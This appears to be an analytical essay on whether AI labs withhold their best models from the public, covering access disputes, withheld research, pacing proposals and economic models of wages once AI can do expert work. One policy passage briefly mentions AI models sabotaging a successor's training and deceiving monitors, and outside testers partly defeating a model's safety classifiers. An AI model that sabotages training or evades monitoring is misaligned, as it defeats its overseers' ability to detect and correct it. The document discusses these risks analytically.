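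Some of the difference between insiders and outsiders comes from compute rather than the models. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. A customer on a $200 monthly plan could use at most about 3 million in that time. However, anyone could buy 31 million tokens of a public model for about $1,250, which a university department could easily afford. A hobbyist can't repeat the laboratory's work on a small budget, but a well-funded institute lacks only access to the laboratory's model.

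### OpenAI and Cursor

A company can also sell to the public but refuse one customer. In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and its Grok models, completed a $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its forthcoming model, Astra. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service by distilling OpenAI's models.

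The cut-off never happened. OpenAI first extended the deadline without setting a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). It then made a new agreement with SpaceX, as Constantin reported on 3 December in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026).

OpenAI's reasons were mostly commercial. It wanted to enforce its contracts and keep a competitor from training on its models' answers. It also cited safety, saying that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra. The evidence can't show how much each reason mattered, or whether they mattered more than the rivalry with Musk, because a company that only wanted to hurt a competitor could have cited the same broken contracts. The reversal doesn't clarify much either. OpenAI says it relies on custom contracts to make large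 partners comply, so a stricter contract might have met its concerns, but it might also have used the threat to get better terms.

The threat was weak in any case. Tunguz reports Cursor's statement that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its traffic. Anthropic increased the amount of Claude available to Cursor on the same day, as economics would predict when one supplier refuses a customer that a near-equal rival can serve.

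### Published proofs, restricted ciphers and drug candidates

Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld some models but published mathematical results produced with them. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, made with a research model the company had not released. Mills also reports that an internal OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical solutions.

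One of OpenAI's results concerned matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers that computers perform constantly, including when they run AI models. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster method, which multiplies two very large tables with *n* rows and *n* columns in about *n*^2.25 arithmetic steps. In November it proved that no method could have a smaller exponent. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) covers the result. Outside researchers have since found their own proof that the faster method works.

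In December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. An internal model constructed a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a computer proof checker accepted a formal version, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

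In both cases the hardest intellectual work took place inside a company, on a model that outsiders could not use, and everybody received the result for free. A mathematician in Lagos can teach the theorem or build on it without paying Anthropic, but she can't give the same model a question of her own. The companies choose which problems their internal models work on, so outsiders get answers to questions that interested somebody at the company. This supports the delamination hypothesis about where the work is done, but not about who benefits.

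We shouldn't expect AI companies to share results that could earn money as freely as they have shared proofs. A theorem is hard to sell because a buyer has to read the proof to judge it, and after reading it has no need to buy it. A famous proof is also excellent advertising for a company that sells AI. The companies therefore gave up little by publishing and probably benefited. Outsiders also can't count the results the companies chose not to publish.

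Anthropic and OpenAI have limited access to their findings in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. They announced this on 5 December 2026 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, which both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, asked them to pause this research, but their statement did not announce a pause.

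Publishing a way to break a cipher before anyone has replaced it would help thieves, so the public safety case for secrecy is strong. But secrecy also makes such a finding valuable to whoever holds it, and an intelligence agency might prefer that nobody fixed the weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The companies revealed that the findings exist, which a firm seeking a private advantage would have avoided, but outsiders have to take their word for how serious the weaknesses are.

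Drug design is a better test of the hypothesis, because a new drug can make money. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its protein designers' work about tenfold. In one study, Mythos 5 produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 target proteins, and Anthropic said it was investigating them. Meanwhile, Anthropic was sending most public requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, so the unemployed chemist could not have rented the tool that Anthropic's own scientists were using to design drugs.

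Anthropic had a serious safety reason for the block. The skills that help a model design a virus shell for gene therapy could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and Mythos-class models had beaten specialised ones at a step in that work. Anthropic also planned to admit a small number of outside researchers, and life scientists can now apply for access. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it blocked biology to protect a drug business. But a block with that motive would have had much the same effect on other drug designers, and AI laboratories were by then entering drug discovery. Outsiders could distinguish the two motives only by Anthropic's later conduct. If it kept refusing qualified chemists after its safeguards had improved, for example, that would suggest a commercial motive.

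### Who should be able to use the best models?

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026), Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Wheeler propose banning model suppliers from discriminating between customers. A supplier could not cut off a customer for competing with it, give that customer slower or more expensive service, or use the customer's data to build a copy of its product. Their precedent is the law that made railways, and later telegraph and telephone companies, serve everyone on equal terms. They report that application developers paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before.

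Existing law does not go that far. European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not those a provider drops, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). The European Commission has also decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act, which restrains large online platforms, to generative AI.

The Cursor dispute shows the main difficulty with their rule. An AI company that serves a competitor may be helping to train its replacement, whereas a railway that carries a competitor's coal loses only coal sales. Musk's admission means that OpenAI's complaint was not just an excuse. A law would need one exception for customers who break their contracts and another for dangerous abilities. Without the second, it would have made Project Glasswing illegal. Suppliers would use these exceptions against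 rivals, and a regulator would have to judge each case knowing much less than the supplier.

Other proposals concern the period before a model reaches any customer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would include a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei is mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors with less and less human involvement. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun to admit some evaluators and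 has promised to try a 14-day waiting period.

Most critics say this delay is too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are middle values from a wide range of forecasts. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculates more simply that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, waiting 14 days each time gains 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build the most powerful AI first.

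There may also be a business motive. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions in a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A slower race would save every company money. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it does not make Amodei's safety argument wrong.

The more important problem for access is that Amodei's waiting period does not require companies to release anything. A company could keep a new model to itself for the whole 90 days and trade shares with it, as long as it did not use the model to build the next one. Evaluators would know what the model could do, but the public couldn't use it.

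The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would add that missing requirement. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Without this rule, he expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. If progress speeds up, a three-month delay will mean a larger difference in ability. Releasing a model also takes effort that a company could put into research, such as building safeguards and working with lawyers and cloud partners. Each release that threatens another group of workers could provoke the government. Revenue from today's model also matters less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.

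Patel would let companies take the time to build safeguards, and the public version could refuse dangerous requests. He argues that if the best models are too dangerous to release, they are even less fit to build their successors. For instance, a monitoring system that can't catch a model helping with a bioweapon can't be trusted to catch one sabotaging the next model's training. He claims that any problem a company must solve before public release is one it must solve anyway before it lets a model build another.

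Patel's claim is too strong, because public release exposes a model to hostile users. A model that faithfully follows instructions may be safe with a company's own researchers but dangerous with a poisoner, who can try thousands of ways around its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a general method of defeating Fable 5's classifiers in a brief period of testing, and Anthropic concedes that ruling out such methods is probably impossible. Patel's argument about monitoring is stronger, since a company needs to detect a deceptive model wherever it runs. But if a model's only problem were misuse by outsiders, his rule would force a company to either accept that danger or do its research with an older model. Patel might welcome the delay, but laboratories in countries without the rule would not have to wait.

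Patel's rule would also permit two kinds of withholding. First, he would allow public models to refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them to catch up. Outsiders could therefore still lack the ability that laboratories may value most. Second, the rule applies only when a company uses a model to build its successor. A company could keep its best model to itself for designing drugs, build the next one with an older model that the public already had, and still comply.

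## What happens to skilled human work when AI can solve the hardest problems?

If AI laboratories sell access to their best models, any firm can rent one instead of hiring a chemist or a lawyer. In several economic models, the people with the rarest skills gain and the people just below them lose. Who gains and who loses depends largely on whether the AI can work unaided and on how scarce computing time is.

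### Workers, solvers and the cost of help

Firms usually arrange skilled work so that experts see only the problems other people can't solve. A junior lawyer, for example, drafts contracts and takes any difficult clauses to a partner. The economist Luis Garicano modeled this arrangement in 2000, and Ide and Talamàs (2025) added AI to the model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*.

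In the model, a person's knowledge is a number *z* between 0 and 1. A problem's difficulty is also a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A person can solve any problem whose difficulty is no greater than her *z*, so someone with *z* = 0.2 solves a fifth of the problems she meets. Each person has one unit of time, enough to take on one problem. She can work alone, or she can join a firm as a worker, try the problem first, and pass it to a solver if she fails. The solver spends *h* units of time on each problem she receives, whether or not she can solve it.

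Nobody can tell in advance how hard a problem is or who could solve it. The knowledge involved is tacit, meaning people pick it up through experience and can't write it down as rules. The cheapest arrangement is for less knowledgeable people to try each problem first.

A worker with knowledge *z* fails with probability 1 − *z*, and so uses *h*(1 − *z*) of a solver's time. One solver can support

*n(z) = 1 / [h(1 − z)]*

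workers. If a question takes half a unit of time and the workers know 0.2, a solver can support 2.5 of them on average. With a solver who knows 0.85, those 2.5 workers complete about 2.1 cases. The same people working separately would complete 1.35. Competition decides how the firm divides the extra output. The best solvers end up with the best workers, who ask fewer questions and so let a solver spread her knowledge over more cases.

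### Adding an AI that can work alone

Ide and Talamàs add an AI that turns compute into agents, all with the same knowledge, *z*<sub>AI</sub>. An autonomous agent can do whatever a person with that knowledge could, including taking on cases and answering other people's questions. Every firm can rent agents at the same price. There are more agents than people have time to work with, but always more work than people and agents together can do. Each spare agent works alone and completes *z*<sub>AI</sub> cases on average, so competition sets an agent's rent at that amount.

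In Ide and Talamàs's model, a basic AI knows about as much as workers did before it arrived. It makes routine work cheaper, which raises demand for solvers, the people who help with problems workers can't solve. The most knowledgeable people move to supervising AI agents, and the best former workers take their places, so basic AI pushes people towards harder problems. The least knowledgeable now compete with machines and get help from people who know less than their old helpers did. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks by Beane and Anthony, who found that junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors used to help with. This fits the model, but it is only one case.

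An advanced AI can solve about the same problems as the people others used to ask for help, so help becomes cheap. The least knowledgeable people ask the AI instead, and the weaker human problem solvers, who can't compete with it, go back to routine work. The most knowledgeable people still gain, because they can hand their routine work to AI agents and work only on the problems the agents can't solve.

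A person who knows exactly as much as the AI always loses, because an employer can rent an agent instead of hiring her. Any winners are among the people who know the most or the least. Some of those who know the most always win, provided that the AI can't solve every problem and that answering a question doesn't take too long. Some of those who know the least win only if the AI is good enough.

### Three people and one AI

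Suppose a large market for legal work has knowledge spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each question takes half a unit of a solver's time. Ide and Talamàs use the same assumptions for their own illustrations. A trainee knows 0.2, a senior lawyer 0.8, and a leading expert 1, so the expert can solve any case. Each solved case pays $1,000. Solving the model's equations for one AI at a time gives these incomes per unit of time:

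| AI available | Trainee (0.2) | Senior lawyer (0.8) | Leading expert (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $448 | $889 | $1,578 |
| Basic (0.425), autonomous | $330 | $1,304 | $2,000 |
| Advanced (0.85), autonomous | $510 | $817 | $2,000 |
| Advanced (0.85), answers questions only | $850 | $884 | $1,239 |
| Able to solve everything (1), autonomous | $600 | $900 | $1,000 |

Before AI, the trainee takes her questions to someone who can solve 85 percent of cases. With the basic AI, that person moves to supervising agents, and the trainee's new helper can solve only 62 percent. The trainee's pay falls by about a quarter. The senior lawyer, who used to help beginners, now supervises 3.5 agents. She and the agents complete $2,783 worth of cases, and she keeps what is left after paying $1,478 to rent them.

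With the advanced AI, the trainee pays $340 instead of $406 for help almost as good as she had before AI. The senior lawyer knows slightly less than the AI and can no longer earn a living by answering questions. She goes back to ordinary cases, passes the hard ones to someone better, and earns 8 percent less than she did before AI. The expert makes $2,000 with either AI. She has time for two questions and can answer both.

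In the last row, an agent can solve every problem the expert can, including the hardest, so nobody will pay her more than the agent's rent, and her income halves. The trainee and the senior lawyer earn more than they did before AI. Ide and Talamàs prove that the most knowledgeable people necessarily lose in this case. The fall is abrupt, since the expert would still earn $2,000 if AI could solve only 99 percent of cases. But she would need 200 agents to fill her time with the remaining 1 percent, so she would keep that income only while compute is very plentiful and other people don't get to those cases first.

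### Advice without autonomy

In the fourth row, the AI is as knowledgeable as in the third but can only answer questions, perhaps because a law forbids it to do more. The spare agents have nothing to do, so their rent falls to zero and the trainee keeps the full value of the cases she completes with the AI's help. The expert loses the agents that would have done her routine work and earns less than she did before AI.

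The least knowledgeable people therefore do best when AI only gives advice, while the most knowledgeable do best when it works on its own. Total output is higher when AI works on its own because no compute sits idle, so a government that restricted AI to giving advice would increase equality but reduce total output.

This difference also helps explain why early studies of AI at work seemed to disagree. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of a customer-support centre where an AI assistant that only gave advice greatly improved the work of less skilled staff and did little for experienced staff. Another study found that after ChatGPT appeared, firms advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones. Those firms may have seen AI as a substitute for junior staff. Results from AI assistants are therefore a poor guide to what happens when agents carry out whole projects.

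### AI that is strong at some things and weak at others

The model puts people and AI on a single scale, so whoever knows more can solve everything the other can. Real AI systems are more uneven. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024, revised July 2026) gives each problem two kinds of difficulty. The AI handles one better than people do and the other worse, and solving a problem requires overcoming both. The AI tries each problem first and passes the ones it can't solve to a person. Compute is again plentiful, so competition gives people the whole gain from working with the AI. A person's wage then equals the chance that she succeeds where the AI has failed, multiplied by the value of a solved problem.

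Suppose there are 100 problems. The AI can solve 60, including 20 that a person could also solve. The person can solve 20 of the 40 that the AI can't. She would solve 40 percent of the problems if she worked alone, but she solves 50 percent when she gets only the ones the AI has failed to solve, and her wage is 50 percent of the value of a solved problem.

Now suppose the AI improves at what it already does well, and solves five more problems that neither it nor the person could solve before. Only 35 problems then reach her and she still solves 20, so her wage rises to 57 percent. In the model, this kind of progress always raises her wage.

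Progress in the AI's weak area can raise or lower the person's wage. Suppose the AI learns to solve five of her problems and ten that neither could solve. She is now needed for 15 problems instead of 20, but only 25 reach her instead of 40, and her wage rises to 60 percent. She has lost some work, but she also spends less time on problems she can't solve. If the AI had instead learned eight of hers and four of the others, she would have solved 12 of 28 and her wage would have fallen to 43 percent. Her wage rises when the AI removes a larger share of the problems she would have failed than of those she would have solved, and falls when it removes a smaller share.

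That calculation assumes that the person can't build on the AI's unfinished work. Suppose instead that, by combining what they know, they can solve 12 of the 20 problems that neither can solve alone. Her wage starts higher, at 80 percent. But when the AI learns to solve the same 15 problems as in the favourable case, she would have helped to solve all 15, and her wage drops to 68 percent. If people and AI can combine their knowledge perfectly, progress in the AI's weak area always lowers wages.

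Current AI systems may be closer to the first assumption. Ide and Talamàs quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that AI tools "either succeed or they fail" and have been bad at producing partial progress. He is describing only mathematics. An AI that explained its failed attempts well would change the result. It would also make people more productive immediately, so better explanations would raise wages at first but leave them more exposed to later AI progress.

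An earlier draft of *The Turing Valley* (2026) works out which AI would maximise people's income. If knowledge combines well and people are very good at one thing, the best AI is useless at that one thing and perfect at everything else. If knowledge doesn't combine and people are very weak at something, the best AI is as good as possible at everything. In that case, people do the work themselves and ask the AI their questions.

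The wage results also hold only if compute is plentiful relative to human time. When compute is scarce, some people have to work without it, and the owners of the machines receive the gain from combining labor with compute. An improvement that raises wages in an economy with plentiful compute could therefore raise only the owners' income in one where compute is scarce.

### Teams of people against copies of one model

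An AI that beats every individual may still lose to a firm. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind give an example with six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers, who score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill *c* and its average writing skill *w*:

*L = 2 / (1/c + 1/w)*

This kind of average penalises weakness in either skill. A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. Together they average 5 at each skill, so their competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both skills would beat any of the twelve people working alone but lose to a balanced pair. Adding copies of the AI would not raise its score above 4, because every copy has the same weaknesses. Imas and his co-authors call the advantage of a mixed team "mosaic intelligence".

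A firm also needs its members to work well together. Human firms grow less productive per person beyond a certain size, as details get lost between colleagues and departments pursue their own aims. In the example, the best size is six, or seven with a coordinator who is poor at both tasks but good at making teams function. Copies of an AI might escape this limit, since they can pass one another their complete working state and pursue the same objective. If a large firm of *m* members produces roughly in proportion to *m*<sup>k</sup>, output per member eventually falls as the firm grows when *k* is below 1, but keeps rising when *k* is above 1. In the second case, a single giant AI firm can undercut everyone else in a big enough market.

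In the example, the two kinds of progress affect people's wages differently. An AI copy costs 1 to run, and people stop working if their pay falls below 0.25. Before AI, specialists (coders and writers) earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41. An AI about as good as the average person puts nobody out of work, but it adds so much output that prices fall, and pay drops to 2.90 for specialists and 1.30 for coordinators. When the AI becomes better than anyone at both tasks, with *k* still below 1, pay falls to 0.39 for specialists and 0.48 for coordinators. Coordinators now earn more because they can organise very capable machines. If *k* then rises above 1, coordinators lose their jobs, while specialists still find work in a small niche market because they are cheaper than compute. The calculation stops just after the AI has overtaken people at everything, and *Organizing Intelligence* does not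 consider how further progress would affect the specialists.

People disappear from production altogether if the AI is better than every possible mix of people, at coordination as well as at the tasks, and a copy costs no more to run than the lowest wage people will accept. People remain employed if a copy costs at least as much to run as that wage and some firm that includes people can produce more per member than the AI can alone.

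How fast people lose their jobs depends on whether they work in the same firms as AI. If people and AI complement each other inside the same firms, each improvement in the AI replaces a few more people. If they work in separate firms, all the human firms can fail together once AI firms become slightly cheaper. In one version of the example, the AI's coordination improves steadily and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at a single point. Employment would have changed little before then, and the improvement that triggered the losses might have been too small to show up in any test of the AI's abilities.

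AI teams seem to be well short of the threshold. *Organizing Intelligence* cites experiments by Toby Ord that put the exponent between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by about 40 to 60 percent. These estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, so they probably understate what AI teams are worth. Agents can copy a whole codebase to one another instantly but still disagree about who should do what. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said trained teams easily fall back into working independently. The DeepMind researchers present their results as scenarios, not forecasts, and expect regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI providers would stop one firm from taking over a market.

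Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), give another reason to expect large AI firms. What an AI learns in one industry may carry over to others, and if coordination is easy, a firm can keep expanding into new ones. A human firm would have to hire and manage new specialists each time.

### Losing the easy or the hard part of a job

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts from the job, whereas the discussion so far has started from a worker with a fixed amount of knowledge looking for a place in a firm. In the paper's model, a job is a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. Anyone who holds the job must be able to do every task that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies.

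When a machine takes over the easy tasks in a job, fewer people qualify for the work that is left, so pay rises and employment falls. Taking over the hard tasks has the opposite effect, because more people qualify. Computers have had both effects. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them to sort out the discrepancies. Between 1980 and 2018, their real wages rose by 39 percent and their numbers fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking after computers took over the pricing and record-keeping that had required training. Over the same period, their wages fell by 13 percent and their numbers rose by 175 percent.

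Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They measured the expertise a task requires by the words in its official description, on the theory that rare words from a single field indicate specialised knowledge. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 percent. The wage evidence is strong, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the employment evidence. There may be fewer accounting clerks because each one does more work and firms need only so much of it.

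AI can have opposite effects within one profession. Automating routine code removes the easy part of a senior software engineer's job, leaving more time for design, but it removes the hard part of a junior engineer's job. Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall as a result, and they expect more people to enter the field who know what they want to build but have little technical training. In medicine, AI diagnosis could lower doctors' pay and raise nurse practitioners' pay, if regulators let nurse practitioners do the work.

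These predictions apply to AI that does part of a job. If AI does all the expert tasks, anyone can enter the occupation, and its pay falls to the level of other work that needs no training. In the formal model, automation always raises total output but always leaves some people worse off.

### Which assumptions lead to delamination?

None of these models produces the strong form of delamination. In all of them, any firm can get the AI at the market price, so it can't be withheld. Firms also sell to an open market, so the AI tier never trades only with itself. Some versions come close to the weak form.

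In the first Ide and Talamàs model nobody is unemployed and people's total income rises. But a person in the example can earn at most $2,000, while each advanced agent earns $850 for its owner. With 1,000 agents for every person, the owners of compute would receive at least 425 times as much as everybody else combined. Whether that amounts to concentration depends on how many people own the compute, which the model leaves open. (What happens to wages across a whole economy is a question for models of growth.)

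People keep their jobs in that model because there is always more work than people and agents can do. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy with so much compute that the work runs out first. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, which includes everyone if the AI can solve every problem. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so the difference in employment comes entirely from whether compute or work is scarcer.

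Autor and Thompson avoid this outcome by assuming that every occupation contains some simple tasks that machines never take over. In their model, expertise can therefore become worthless, but people are still needed for those tasks. They separately discuss a future in which human labour is no longer scarce and most people have nothing to sell.

*Organizing Intelligence* comes closest to describing an AI tier, with firms that employ nobody and can dominate a large market. This again depends on cheap compute, and also on AI that coordinates better than people do. But rivals can rent the same AI at the same cost, so even a dominant firm only breaks even, and its customers receive the gains through lower prices. Concentrated profits would require a further assumption that something keeps rivals out, such as exclusive access to the best model.

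In the first Ide and Talamàs model, exclusive access would return wages to their level before AI. If AI agents never worked with people, people would pair up as they did before, and the trainee would again earn $448 and the expert $1,578. They would miss out on what AI could have added to their incomes. This result assumes that AI firms don't lower the price of what people sell or compete with them for land and energy.

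## What do growth models predict for wages once computers can do all valuable work?

Models of firms show how a given AI changes the pay of trainees and experts, but they hold the amount of compute fixed. Economists use growth models to predict wages across a whole economy as compute keeps growing. The predicted labour share of income ranges from zero to 100 percent, mainly because economists disagree about whether there is any essential task that machines can never do at any price.

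### Tasks and weak links

Most growth models of automation divide production into tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Their predictions depend heavily on how well more of one task makes up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers use about *σ* percent more of it relative to the other. When *σ* is below 1, the extra use doesn't offset the lower price, so the cheaper task's share of total spending falls. If X-ray readings become free, for example, a hospital will order more of them but spend its whole budget on nurses, surgeons and beds.

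Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, assume that tasks complement one another in this way, so that the scarcest tasks, the "weak links", limit output. If *X<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of task *i* that people or machines complete, output in a simple version is

*Y = (Σ X<sub>i</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>*

With two tasks and *σ* = ½, this becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*X*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*X*<sub>2</sub>). If machines complete 100 units of one task and people complete 100 units of the other, output is 50, and under competition people and the machines' owners each receive 25. If the machines instead complete a million units while people still complete 100, output only doubles, to just under 100. People receive almost all of it, because another unit of the machines' task adds almost nothing to output. Their income nearly quadruples, while the machine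 owners' income falls from 25 to about 0.01.

Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming is the standard example.

Machines also take over new tasks, which raises their owners' share of income. In Aghion and colleagues' model, the falling price of whatever machines already make works against this by lowering the owners' share. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so people end up with almost nothing to do. People still earn about two-thirds of national income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. This result holds only if automation is slow enough relative to investment. If it is too fast, the owners' share goes to 100 percent.

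Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the same reasoning to estimate how much unlimited AI would add to US GDP. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent if *σ* is ½, and by less than 1 percent at their baseline of 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by only 18 percent.

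That calculation is a problem for the delamination hypothesis. Once intellectual work is unlimited and sold in a competitive market, its price falls to zero, so it is no longer the most valuable work. The third of national income that it used to earn goes to whoever does the other work. A company that owned such an AI could keep a large part of that third only by restricting supply.

### Restrepo's bottlenecks

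In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that there are no permanent weak links, because AI developers eventually learn to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the stock of compute grows without limit. Restrepo is a Yale economist who joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025.

Restrepo means every kind of work. For physical work, computers control machines, and he counts the energy they need as part of compute. For social work, he argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would still insist on a human one. If some people did, satisfying them would just take more compute. Restrepo's AGI is a way of turning compute into work, and it may be too expensive to use for many jobs.

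He then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* is essential to growth, in the sense that output can't grow forever unless the amount of this work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows forever. *Supplementary work* is work that people value, but output can keep growing while the amount and value of this work stay within bounds. As possible bottlenecks he lists food, shelter, energy, logistics, science, decision-making and national security. His candidates for supplementary work include literature, hospitality, customer support, design and the work of judges, and he suspects that academic economics belongs there too. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements, and both groups include intellectual work, with science among the bottlenecks and design and judging among the supplementary work.

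Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people run the electricity grid. The number of people limits the amount of grid work, so the value of an extra hour of grid work rises without limit as the rest of the economy grows. But a computer could do that hour of work with a fixed amount of compute, and a unit of compute doesn't become more valuable as the stock of compute grows. Eventually an hour of grid work is worth more than the compute needed to replace it, and the grid company switches to computers.

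This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that AI should do what it is relatively best at and leave the rest to people. In his lecture slides, Restrepo replies with the example of an economy in which AI makes bread and people make wine. Growing compute increases the supply of bread but not of wine, and he asks what good a world of abundant bread and no wine would be.

In a made-up example, output is the square root of the product of the quantities of bread and wine. People can work 100 hours in total, and each hour makes one unit of either good. AI needs one unit of compute to make a unit of bread and four to make a unit of wine, so its comparative advantage is in bread.

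| Units of compute | AI can make wine: output | Pay per hour | Labour share | AI can never make wine: output | Pay per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 1.00 | 3.8% | 1,000 | 5.00 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 250,100 | 1.00 | 0.04% | 10,000 | 50.00 | 50% |

Up to 400 units of compute, comparative advantage works as described in textbooks. AI ends up making all the bread and people all the wine, and pay doubles. Beyond that point, wine is so scarce that it is worth using compute to make it, even though AI is relatively bad at winemaking. An hour of human winemaking then saves four units of compute. Each of those units would produce 0.25 of output elsewhere, so the hour earns 1.00, however much more compute is added.

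### Output, wages and the labour share

Restrepo proves that the same thing happens for almost any way of combining tasks, as long as doubling every input doubles output. The long-run equations need four symbols:

- *Q* is the total stock of compute.
- *H<sub>s</sub>* is the amount of human work available from people with skill *s*.
- *c<sub>s</sub>* is the compute needed to replace one unit of that work, measured in whichever of their tasks is hardest for a computer. Restrepo calls it the skill's compute-equivalent units.
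- *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces.

If all work is bottleneck work, output approaches

*Y = A(Q + Σ c<sub>s</sub>H<sub>s</sub>)*

where the sum runs over all skills. Once computers do some of every kind of work, an hour of human work is worth exactly the compute it frees for other uses. People therefore count as extra compute, and the economy has a single pool of resources. Before AGI, people and machines multiplied each other's output, so that more machines made each worker more valuable. Now they only add to each other.

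The wage for skill *s* is what one more unit of it adds to output:

*w<sub>s</sub> = A c<sub>s</sub>*

Neither term depends on *Q*, so the wage stays where it is while compute grows. Dividing total wages by output gives the labour share:

*labour share = Σ c<sub>s</sub>H<sub>s</sub> / (Q + Σ c<sub>s</sub>H<sub>s</sub>)*

As *Q* grows without limit and the other terms stay fixed, the share falls toward zero. Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn no less than they did before AGI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

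The fall could be quick. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose people and compute initially contribute equally to an income of 100, total compute grows at this rate, and nothing else changes.

| Year | Total wages | Income from compute | National income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
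| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 | 125 | 175 | 28.6% |
| 2 | 50 | 313 | 363 | 13.8% |
| 3 | 50 | 781 | 831 | 6.0% |
| 4 | 50 | 1,953 | 2,003 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 50 | 4,883 | 4,933 | 1.0% |

No worker's pay falls in this table. The labour share falls to about a fiftieth of its starting value because national income grows 49-fold and none of the growth goes to workers. An electrician can buy as much ordinary output in year five as in year zero, but she is much poorer relative to people who own compute. That matters when they compete for scarce goods, such as houses by the sea. A government that taxed only wages would collect no more than before, even though the economy would be 49 times as large.

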